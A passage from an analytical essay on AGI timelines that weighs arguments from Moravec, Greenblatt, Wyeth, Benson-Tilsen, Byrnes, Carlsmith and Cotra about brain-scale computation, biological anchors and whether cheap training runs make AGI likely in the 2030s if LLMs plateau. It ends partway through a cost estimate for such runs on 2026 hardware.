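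Moravec's forecasts also kept moving. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years, for a supercomputer. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s a $1,000 one by about 2030. By 2009, as Katja Grace (2015) of the forecasting project AI Impacts notes, he thought it would take another 20 to 30 years to close the gap. He changed the dates because money didn't arrive, because hardware prices fell faster or slower than he expected, or because he raised his estimate of the brain. He never changed them because of how long people would need to work out the algorithms. In 1974 he assumed that the algorithms could be evolved on the computer as it grew.

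AI has since advanced very quickly while researchers got far more computation, which seems to support Moravec. But much of that advance came from LLMs. If LLMs plateau, then companies went well past brain scale (GPT-4 used about 2e25 FLOP, some 70 times the usual lifetime figure) without finding the missing ideas. A defender can reasonably answer that the companies weren't looking for them, because they spent the computation on improving LLMs. But then the number of people looking matters at least as much as the price of a run.

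### Wyeth and Greenblatt

In June 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, responded to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* by arguing that the success of LLMs is the only reason people have very short timelines. If LLMs won't scale to AGI, he saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next 5 or 10 years. He pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, assuming there is one. He added that if LLMs showed some intelligence and then plateaued, this wouldn't mean AI was one simple insight away from success.

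Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered him a reason. A run of 3e23 FLOP, perhaps roughly a human lifetime's worth, then cost about $200,000, and he expected it to cost only around $30,000 five years later, so $20 million would buy more than 600 runs instead of 100. He added that the world was increasing its computation by many orders of magnitude, some of which might go to things other than LLMs, and investing much more in AI research. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that the computation used in the largest training runs will grow about 3.5-fold a year, a bit slower than before but still tenfold every 22 months.

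Greenblatt wrote that *if* you thought AGI might arrive once people could afford lots of runs at around human scale, along with some much larger ones, then that point had now come. Someone who never believed this learns very little from the fall in prices. Someone might believe it because they accept the lifetime anchor, an assumption in a well-known forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra that training AGI takes about as much computation as a person's brain performs while they grow up. Greenblatt noted that under that assumption, most of the probability falls within the next ten years.

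Greenblatt didn't think these reasons alone should take anyone above about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Wyeth called the argument plausible but not compelling, and worried that people have come to expect AGI in a decade or so, even if the current wave fizzles, by repeating the belief without rechecking it. Greenblatt said he didn't expect AGI that soon in that case, and gave it about a 20% chance over the next decade, depending on how progress fizzles. By the end it was unclear whether the two still disagreed.

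The 25% is a limit on how far the reasons unrelated to LLMs should move someone, while the 20% is a conditional forecast. Greenblatt also thinks a new paradigm could build on LLMs even if LLMs alone aren't enough. A forecaster who counts such hybrids as LLMs would have to exclude them from the 20%.

### From 20% to "most likely"

A month later a pseudonymous commenter, Noosphere89, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same exchange. Responding to the dialogue between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, Noosphere89 wrote that if LLMs plateau, AGI will come "in the 2030s most likely", because people can now experiment more cheaply with as much computation as a human brain uses. The comment links to Greenblatt's as support.

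The two agree in a weak sense of "most likely". Suppose Greenblatt's 20% comes from a constant hazard rate, meaning that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The rate is then about 2.2% a year. Counting from mid-2025, AGI has an 18% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 14% in the 2040s and less in every later decade. The 2030s are the most likely decade, but the odds are more than four to one against AGI arriving then. Any low, constant hazard rate gives the same ranking, because the first full decade gets the largest share.

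Noosphere89 seems to mean more than this, since they also write in the comment that timelines are probably short even if LLMs plateau. For AGI to be more likely than not to arrive in the 2030s, the hazard rate would have to be at least 6.7% a year from 2030, three times Greenblatt's. Cheaper runs can't explain the difference, because Greenblatt has already included them in his 20%.

The stronger conclusion needs a further premise about how much is missing. Noosphere89's premise is that the lack of continual learning and long-term memory explains most of what LLMs can't do. People who get stuck on a task often solve it by building on small successes, whereas an LLM forgets its successes and repeats itself in loops. Noosphere89 thinks that once both gaps are taken into account, "there's little mystery left to explain". On this view, researchers would be able to test brain-sized designs constantly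 by the 2030s, and ordinary engineering should be enough to fill the gaps.

On this account, only a couple of ideas are missing, researchers already know roughly what they are, and brain-scale runs are a good way to get them working. Someone who accepts all of that could reasonably give a probability well above 20%, but Greenblatt's comments don't support this account. Neither he nor Noosphere89 defined AGI in these comments, so part of the gap between them may come from different standards.

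### One missing ingredient or many

Benson-Tilsen had answered this kind of reasoning two years earlier, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). People often tell him that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning, self-play or AI that does AI research. He replies that a bridge doesn't stand up merely because nobody can see anything stopping it; someone has to know enough to design one that holds weight. Someone who notices that LLMs lack memory has identified one problem, but hasn't designed a system that would work once it had memory.

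He also thinks people imagine the best possible version of a technique and then credit the existing version with its strengths. Self-play, for example, worked very well for AlphaZero, and in a loose sense it is also how evolution produced humans and how children learn from playing with each other. But evolution and children's play have much more structure than a board game against a copy of oneself, so success with the simple version doesn't show that the richer one is close.

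When Noosphere89 named continual learning and memory, Benson-Tilsen called it a good example of the same mistake. He guesses that people make this mistake by imagining their own thinking without some ability and then with it, and assuming that an LLM would gain as much as they would. A person who starts getting feedback from the world improves enormously, but this depends on a lot of other mental machinery that an LLM may not have.

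Noosphere89 conceded that a system with both additions might no longer count as an LLM, but still expected normal iteration to close the gap. Demski's point that developers can retry as often as they like supports this expectation, since cheaper runs allow more retries. Retries help most when somebody can tell that a run came close. A researcher who needs five ideas and has two may see no improvement and give up on both.

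Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, of which people have few so far. His 2023 essay suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another. If each idea takes g years to find on average, and k of them have to come in sequence, the chance of having them all within T years is

1 − e⁻ˣ (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!), where x = T/g.

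With made-up numbers, the chance of finding everything within 15 years looks like this:

| Ideas still missing | One idea every 5 years | One idea every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 | 58% | 94% |
| 5 | 18% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |

Wyeth's complaint about "one simple insight" concerns the number of missing ideas (the table's rows), while the argument from cheap runs concerns the pace of research (the columns). The effect of a faster pace depends on how many ideas are missing, which nobody knows. If five are missing, doubling the pace changes the forecast greatly. It matters much less if only one is missing, because researchers would probably find it anyway, or if ten are missing, because the chance stays low at either pace.

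Benson-Tilsen doubts that computation changes the pace much. He was responding to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and its risks, who had argued in an interview that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high because computation is growing so quickly through the range of amounts AGI might require. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would follow if every necessary input were growing. But he thinks one necessary input is people doing deep, original work on the nature of intelligence, and their number has grown much less. Many new AI researchers work on variations of existing ideas, and adding people barely helps when one insight has to come before the next.

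His odds in 2023 were 3–10% over the following 10 to 15 years and 40–45% over the roughly 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He uses a demanding idea of AGI, a system that changes the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. These odds are guesses, because he says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is necessary. Greenblatt's 20% for a similar period is two to seven times as high as the 3–10%.

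### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years from 2025 includes all of the 2030s, but he reaches it by a different argument from the one about cheap runs. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and that in people it is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm from a random start. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

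Byrnes guesses that training an AGI of this kind would take 1,000 times less computation than companies were using to train LLMs in 2022. With GPT-4 as the baseline, that is about 2e22 FLOP, a fifteenth of Greenblatt's lifetime figure, and would cost around $13,000 at Greenblatt's price. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough.

If that is right, recent price falls can't have much effect on the date. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on GPT-3 in 2020, so plenty of groups have been able to afford runs of the right size for years, and something else has held the discovery back. Byrnes says the bottleneck is research by people who play with toy models and publish what they find. If his estimate of the computation is right, the idea will be cheaper to test once someone has it, but that is no particular reason to expect it in the 2030s.

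Byrnes bases the range mostly on how fast AI has changed before. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Along the way, companies had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, both of which the next paradigm could use. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, judging by where people are now, but he also doesn't rule out 2050 or later. He points out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers with a long-standing million-dollar prize, could be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find.

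Byrnes is much more definite about what happens after the discovery. Once the new paradigm does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, he thinks it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run.

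He bases this on a contrast with LLMs, which he thinks get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful early but then keeps them near human level. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would be useless for a long time, and by the time it could do anything LLMs can't, it would have nearly all the parts it needed to go further. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would suddenly make sense.

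### Would a new paradigm arrive gradually?

Greenblatt thinks almost every step of this would take longer. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a worse version of it, and will probably combine it with LLMs and run it on an enormous cluster. He expects this cruder system to arrive more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and to automate large parts of AI research. A simple core can also take a long time to find. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but it took many years of research to get there.

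Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, did so within one training run, but he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation improved its play by only 2 to 4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ in skill. Going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human would then take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects a slower rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

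Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. An LLM trained on a baffling remark learns to repeat it, while a smart person who hears it from a colleague asks what it means. He also stressed that his claim covers only the final stage, from an AI that does impressive things LLMs can't do to superintelligence, and not the time needed to reach that stage. Greenblatt answered that humans do learn from imitation, and that a new design could probably use far more of it than the brain does.

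Another participant argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably contains many separately useful innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers might reach a weak AGI with some of them and then need years for the rest. Someone else objected that people who copy a finished machine don't go through the same stages as its inventors. Even if a steam engine took a century to develop, a copy may do nothing until the copier adds the last part.

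Algorithmic progress has made LLMs more efficient through many small steps over years, which seems to favour Greenblatt. Byrnes addresses this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He starts from three estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given performance falls, which agree quite well that it halves every six to eight months. But he considers the usual story of a long tail of improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to how LLMs depend on data and computation, and he doesn't expect it to carry over to brain-like AI.

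Gradual progress could either hasten or delay AGI. Greenblatt imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. That is 3e26 FLOP, or about $200 million at his 2025 price, so a small group could find the idea with cheap runs, but only a rich company could turn it into AGI. Such a company could use the data centres built for LLMs to start before the algorithm was efficient, which would bring AGI sooner. If the remaining innovations are hard to find, the years spent on them would delay it.

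If Greenblatt is right, the new paradigm should first appear as expensive, inefficient systems that beat LLMs at a few things, and each year without such a system makes AGI in the early 2030s less likely. On Byrnes's view, the work would look like a niche subfield until shortly before AGI, so a lack of visible progress in 2030 would be only weak evidence against AGI by 2035.

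## Estimates of the computation a brain uses

Greenblatt's lifetime estimate of 3e23 FLOP and Byrnes's estimate of a single gaming card both depend on how much computation a brain performs. Nobody can measure this directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same tasks as a brain, given the right software.

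The best-known attempt to estimate how much computation the brain uses is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

### Four ways to estimate it

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. In a simple model, a signal's effect on the receiving neuron depends on one number, the strength of the synapse, so each signal might take a single operation. Models that also cover how synapses change with learning and what makes a neuron fire need more. At 1 to 100 operations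 per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, and scales up. Moravec got his figure for the brain by estimating that about 1,000 MIPS would reproduce what the retina does, then multiplying by roughly 100,000 because the brain is so much bigger. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex, the other common starting point, is doing. He takes estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

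The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on its computation. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform in a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

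He only briefly discusses the last method, which uses the amount of information that moves around inside a brain. He hasn't vetted the estimates and mostly hopes somebody else will.

Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The range is wide because neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Better instruments may not be enough to close this gap in understanding. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything, and still couldn't work out how the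 chip processes information.

Experts therefore start from different assumptions. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want proof that more detail is necessary, while others want proof that any of the biology can safely be left out. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably favoured low estimates. But he also finds the arguments for estimates below his range stronger than those for estimates above it, and it is generally easier to show that a given speed is enough than to show that it is the minimum needed.

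His figures also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. In practice, memory and data transfer are often the main limits. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. He didn't have that much memory, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### From one second to a lifetime

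The lifetime figure is a single multiplication. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same brain would perform Greenblatt's 3e23 FLOP in about ten years, and a brain half as fast would take 19. The brain's speed is so uncertain that the two figures are practically the same. Carlsmith's range matters far more, since it runs from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP for a lifetime.

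The table compares this range with three training runs. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is one of the largest published for a single model.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes, if a brain does 10¹³ FLOP per second | Lifetimes, at 10¹⁵ | Lifetimes, at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2e25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
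| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, companies passed one lifetime of computation somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

These models split their computation between network size and data very differently from a brain. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Both runs still used less than 1e24 FLOP because the networks were tiny compared with the brain. A child has a much larger network and far less experience. A "brain-scale run" can therefore mean training a small network on a huge amount of data or a huge network on little data. Companies have almost always done the first, while Gwern's untested recipe would do the second.

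Byrnes expects training to need much less than any of this. A fast gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, or about 3e21 FLOP in a year. It would take 300 years to perform the 1e24 FLOP in Cotra's lifetime figure, so one card could finish in a year only if brain-like training needed several hundred times less computation. Carlsmith's range just about allows for this, since a brain at 10¹³ FLOP per second would also perform 3e21 FLOP in its first ten years. Byrnes's other guess, about 2e22 FLOP, would take the card six years. Both guesses require either that the brain is at or near the bottom of the range, or that good software can learn with less computation than neurons use.

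### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra used brain estimates to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when somebody could afford that much.

The first question has no single answer because, as Epoch AI explains, there is no obvious way to say how much computation "trained" the human brain. Cotra used six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

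| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much as one brain growing up, with a penalty for cruder algorithms | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
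| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The other 10% went to the possibility that training needs more than any of these.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They imagine a network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Scaling laws then suggest how many training examples such a network needs. The cost of training is

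FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the "horizon", or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. Next-word predictions can be scored immediately, while decisions about managing a company might take years to judge. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, the total is about 10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of a year multiplies this by about a million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

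For the evolution anchor, she estimated how much computation all nervous systems perform per second and multiplied it by the time since the first neurons, around 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Most of the total comes from tiny animals. Perhaps 10²¹ nematode worms are alive at any time, and at 10,000 FLOP per second each, they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than all living humans. She said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

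The lifetime anchor matters most for AGI in the 2030s. Cotra multiplied her initial figure of 1e24 by 1,000 because she doubted that researchers in 2020 could match the brain's learning algorithm. Their models already needed far more experience than a person gets. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which an AI would have to learn or be given by its designers. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had also briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, and found that artefacts tend to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. Cotra called the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary". She then raised the median to 1e28 because nobody had yet built such an AI with the computation already available.

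This makes Cotra's lifetime anchor poor support for the argument from cheap runs. Its median is 30,000 times Greenblatt's 3e23, and no small group can afford a run of that size. Greenblatt was referring to these much larger runs when he said that most of the anchor's probability falls within the next ten years. His argument allowed for them, since he imagined many experiments at around human scale and then training runs "of substantially larger scale". Noosphere89's shorter version mentions only the experiments. Cotra also gave this anchor the lowest weight of the six, so her report is not a basis for confidence in it.

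In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She had come to think that AI that automates most AI research would be enough, since it would speed up later progress, and that a model could probably learn such work with short horizons. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had still seen little evidence that AI could learn new skills from as little data as people do, but she moved her dates earlier because she decided that AI could transform the world without this ability, which sceptics about LLMs consider essential.

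### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. His main objection was that the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm. An estimate for the brain applies to the brain's algorithm, and he argued that AGI would probably use one that nobody had thought of yet and that uses computation differently.

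He illustrated this with a challenge, reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, an online collection of passages from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. The challenge is to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, but only the technology of 2006, ten years before AlphaGo. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, which is a factor of 14 over ten years, so by her method the challenge should be feasible. But researchers in 2006 were only just learning how to train networks with many layers, and a larger computer wouldn't have given them the method. The extra computation needed to make up for older technology may be astronomically large if it predates a key idea and quite small if it doesn't, a difference that a smooth yearly rate hides.

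*Open Thread 422* (2026) quotes David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the same blog, who later noticed a related problem. Cotra based her estimate of how far AI lags behind the brain partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though the algorithms of those years would have been completely different.

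Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the anchors but still found them useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used them to set limits on the date of AGI. If a brute-force method would work by some year, a better idea can only make AGI arrive sooner.

That defence is reasonable for someone who believes the brute-force method works, meaning that the techniques of 2020 would produce transformative AI if scaled up by a large but not astronomical amount. Cotra put about an 80% chance on this. Under the plateau hypothesis, it is false for LLMs. Other kinds of deep learning might still succeed at 1e34 FLOP, but a forecaster who assumes a plateau no longer has the main reason to believe in the limit.

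Yudkowsky's objection is also a problem for the argument from cheap runs. If nobody can infer the needs of an unknown algorithm from the brain, then 3e23 FLOP isn't a reliable estimate of what AGI will need, and being able to afford that much proves little. The brain still shows that one algorithm works with roughly that amount. Researchers who try to copy the brain, as Byrnes hopes some will, therefore have a better reason to use the figure than researchers looking for something entirely new.

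### The retrospectives

By 2026, Cotra's original median looked much too late to many people in the field. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, tried to work out why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He relied on a 2025 assessment in which John Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI.

Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. Their efficiency roughly tripled each year, while she had expected it to improve by 30% a year. Computation also grew faster than expected. Together, these raised "effective" computation 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Using Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model moves its median date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

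Cotra had warned that she knew least about this part of the forecast. She based the rate mainly on one image recognition paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because nobody could practise on that task directly. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

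Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because somebody invented something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks he was partly right, since deep learning is succeeding early, but that nothing since 2020 has been the sort of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. A critic replied that reasoning models were such an upheaval, since they changed how performance grows with computation. Another reader disagreed, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so the effect on long-run growth is small.

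This record is good evidence that one can forecast LLM progress from computation. It isn't much help if LLMs plateau, because the smooth trend would then describe systems that stop short of AGI. The yearly tripling of efficiency was also measured mostly on LLMs, and Byrnes expects little of it to carry over to brain-like designs. So the corrected model's date of 2030 applies to the case where LLMs are enough to reach AGI.

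### Why one lifetime rather than evolution?

In their 2025 exchange, Wyeth asked Greenblatt why the requirement should be near one human lifetime and not somewhere closer to evolution on a logarithmic scale. Halfway between 1e24 and 1e41 on such a scale is about 3e32 FLOP, some 600,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Greenblatt answered that one should give some weight to both, but less to evolution because it "seems insanely inefficient". Cotra suggests some obvious ways to beat it, such as using smaller populations and measuring success more precisely than by whether an animal happens to survive and breed. Wyeth replied that evolution may be inefficient, but it also drew on far more data than anyone encounters in one lifetime. If people learn quickly because of what evolution had already built in, a system that starts from nothing can't be expected to do as well on a child's experience.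 Greenblatt and Wyeth nearly agreed in the end, with both putting some weight near each figure.

Noosphere89 is more confident and says that people learn most of their abilities during their own lifetimes. The main evidence is Moravec and Patel's point that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. Cotra puts the genome at 750 megabytes, a quarter of Patel's figure, because each of its roughly three billion base pairs carries two bits rather than a byte. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Even at one bit each, storing their strengths would take over 12 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

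But a small genome could still have taken a lot of work to find. A 12-character password holds very little information, but guessing it can take an enormous number of tries. Evolution may likewise have needed a huge search to find a few megabytes of instructions for building a good learner. Cotra's genome anchor assumes that an AI needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but that each training example lasts for years, so its median estimate is still 3e33 FLOP.

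Cotra was sceptical of that anchor. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, so by the same reasoning about 3e23 FLOP should have been enough to train a mouse-sized network to pick up new video games quickly. Several groups had tried to build systems that learn this way, and by 2020 none had succeeded. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but after far larger training runs.

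Byrnes argues that the cortex learns almost everything from scratch during life, while older structures such as the brainstem supply inborn reflexes and drives. In support, he cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which concluded that the cortex plays very little part in what newborns do. That could be because the cortex has not yet learned anything, or because it matures late on a genetic timetable, as teeth do, so the review alone can't settle the matter.

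Inborn drives may matter even if the cortex starts out blank. A baby with no special interest in faces or speech would learn much less from the same years of experience. Noosphere89 accepts that evolution shaped some parts of the brain directly, and thinks these parts matter most for making AI safe. They may also matter for making it capable. Designers could perhaps write such drives by hand or replace them with a well-chosen curriculum, but they would have to find out which drives are necessary, and each attempt might take another training run.

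The lifetime and evolution estimates measure different things, which resolves much of this dispute. The lifetime figure is the computation needed to run the brain's learning algorithm once, and the evolution figure is the computation used in the search that found it. Someone who already had the algorithm would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to train an AGI, plus whatever it took to replace the inborn parts. Someone without it would also need enough computation to find it. Evolution's search used as much computation as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes. The argument for the 2030s depends on people finding the algorithm with thousands or perhaps millions of brain-scale runs.

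That isn't absurd, because an engineer, unlike evolution, can decide in advance that an idea won't work, copy half of a design from another field, or read a paper about the cortex. But it means that the lifetime figure can be used to estimate the computation for one experiment, not the number of experiments the search will take. Wyeth's question about evolution is about that number, which we can't infer from the small genome or the blank cortex.

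### What runs above lifetime scale show

In 2020, Cotra treated the absence of AGI as evidence about how much computation it would require. She reasoned that if a training run like AlphaStar's, at about 1e23 FLOP, could have produced transformative AI, some company would already have done it because the profits would have been immense. She therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and discounted those up to 1e27, with smaller discounts towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and had little effect on most of the other anchors.

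The same reasoning now counts more strongly against the lifetime anchor. Suppose its median of 1e28 FLOP was right for the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have since tripled in efficiency every year. After six years the requirement would be about 700 times lower, or 1.4e25 FLOP. GPT-4 used slightly more than that, and Grok 4 is estimated to have used about 35 times as much as the requirement. Even if algorithms could improve only a hundredfold from their 2020 level, as Cotra assumed for this anchor, the requirement would be 1e26 FLOP, which is still less than Grok 4 used. This rules out about half of the lifetime anchor's probability for deep learning as companies practise it. The other half is spread over larger training runs, with a very long tail.

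None of this shows how much computation an undiscovered algorithm would need. Whether GPT-4 used a thousand lifetimes of computation or a million, its results are evidence only about its own algorithm. Sceptics such as Byrnes can therefore accept every failure of this kind without changing their estimate.

Companies have been able to afford training runs of around 3e23 FLOP since 2020 at the latest, and nobody has found a brain-like algorithm in that time. How much this counts against the argument depends on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range. If it performs 1e13 FLOP per second, a lifetime is 1e22 FLOP, a tenth of what AlphaStar used in 2019. Experiments are then very cheap, but people have had years to run them without success. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP per second, a lifetime is 1e26 FLOP, which only the very largest recent runs have reached. The lack of success then means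 little, because the search at that scale has barely begun, but the experiments aren't cheap. It is therefore inconsistent to use the low estimate to show that experiments are cheap and the high estimate to explain why none has succeeded.

On the central estimate, large companies have had access to this much computation for about six years, and everyone else for less. Nearly all the known training runs of that size were for LLMs or close relatives of them, so those six years are only weak evidence that there is no other approach to find.

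## What a brain-scale experiment costs and who could run one

Greenblatt expected the price of a run of 3e23 FLOP to fall from $200,000 in mid-2025 to around $30,000 five years later, halving about every 1.8 years. The $200,000 figure was reasonable for an efficient team. The price is now higher than forecast because rents for AI chips rose steeply in 2026.

### Checking the $200,000

Most small groups that train neural networks rent graphics processing units (GPUs) by the hour. In 2025 the standard choice was Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training run gets perhaps 40% of that speed:

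10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour

3 × 10²³ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 208,000 GPU-hours

A thousand H100s would finish in about nine days. At $2 an hour the bill is $417,000, twice Greenblatt's figure.

A lower rent could close the gap, but it would have to be $0.96 an hour, well below what most customers paid. Less precise arithmetic could also close it, because the H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which brings the cost of a run down to $208,000. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, puts one-year H100 contracts at a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. At that rent, an 8-bit run cost $177,000.

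Real runs don't get the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 mostly with 8-bit numbers, on an export version of the H100. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 3.3e24 FLOP. The main training run took 2.66 million GPU-hours, so each GPU did about 1.2e18 FLOP per hour, slightly less than the 16-bit calculation above assumes. At the same efficiency and $2 an hour, 3e23 FLOP would cost about $490,000. Others may do better, because DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than ordinary H100s and its model's design is hard to run efficiently. A fair range for mid-2025 is $200,000 to $500,000, before salaries, failed attempts and smaller, earlier trial runs.

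### The same run in 2026

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists both at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. At 40% of those speeds, the run takes 93,000 GPU-hours in 16-bit or 46,000 in 8-bit.

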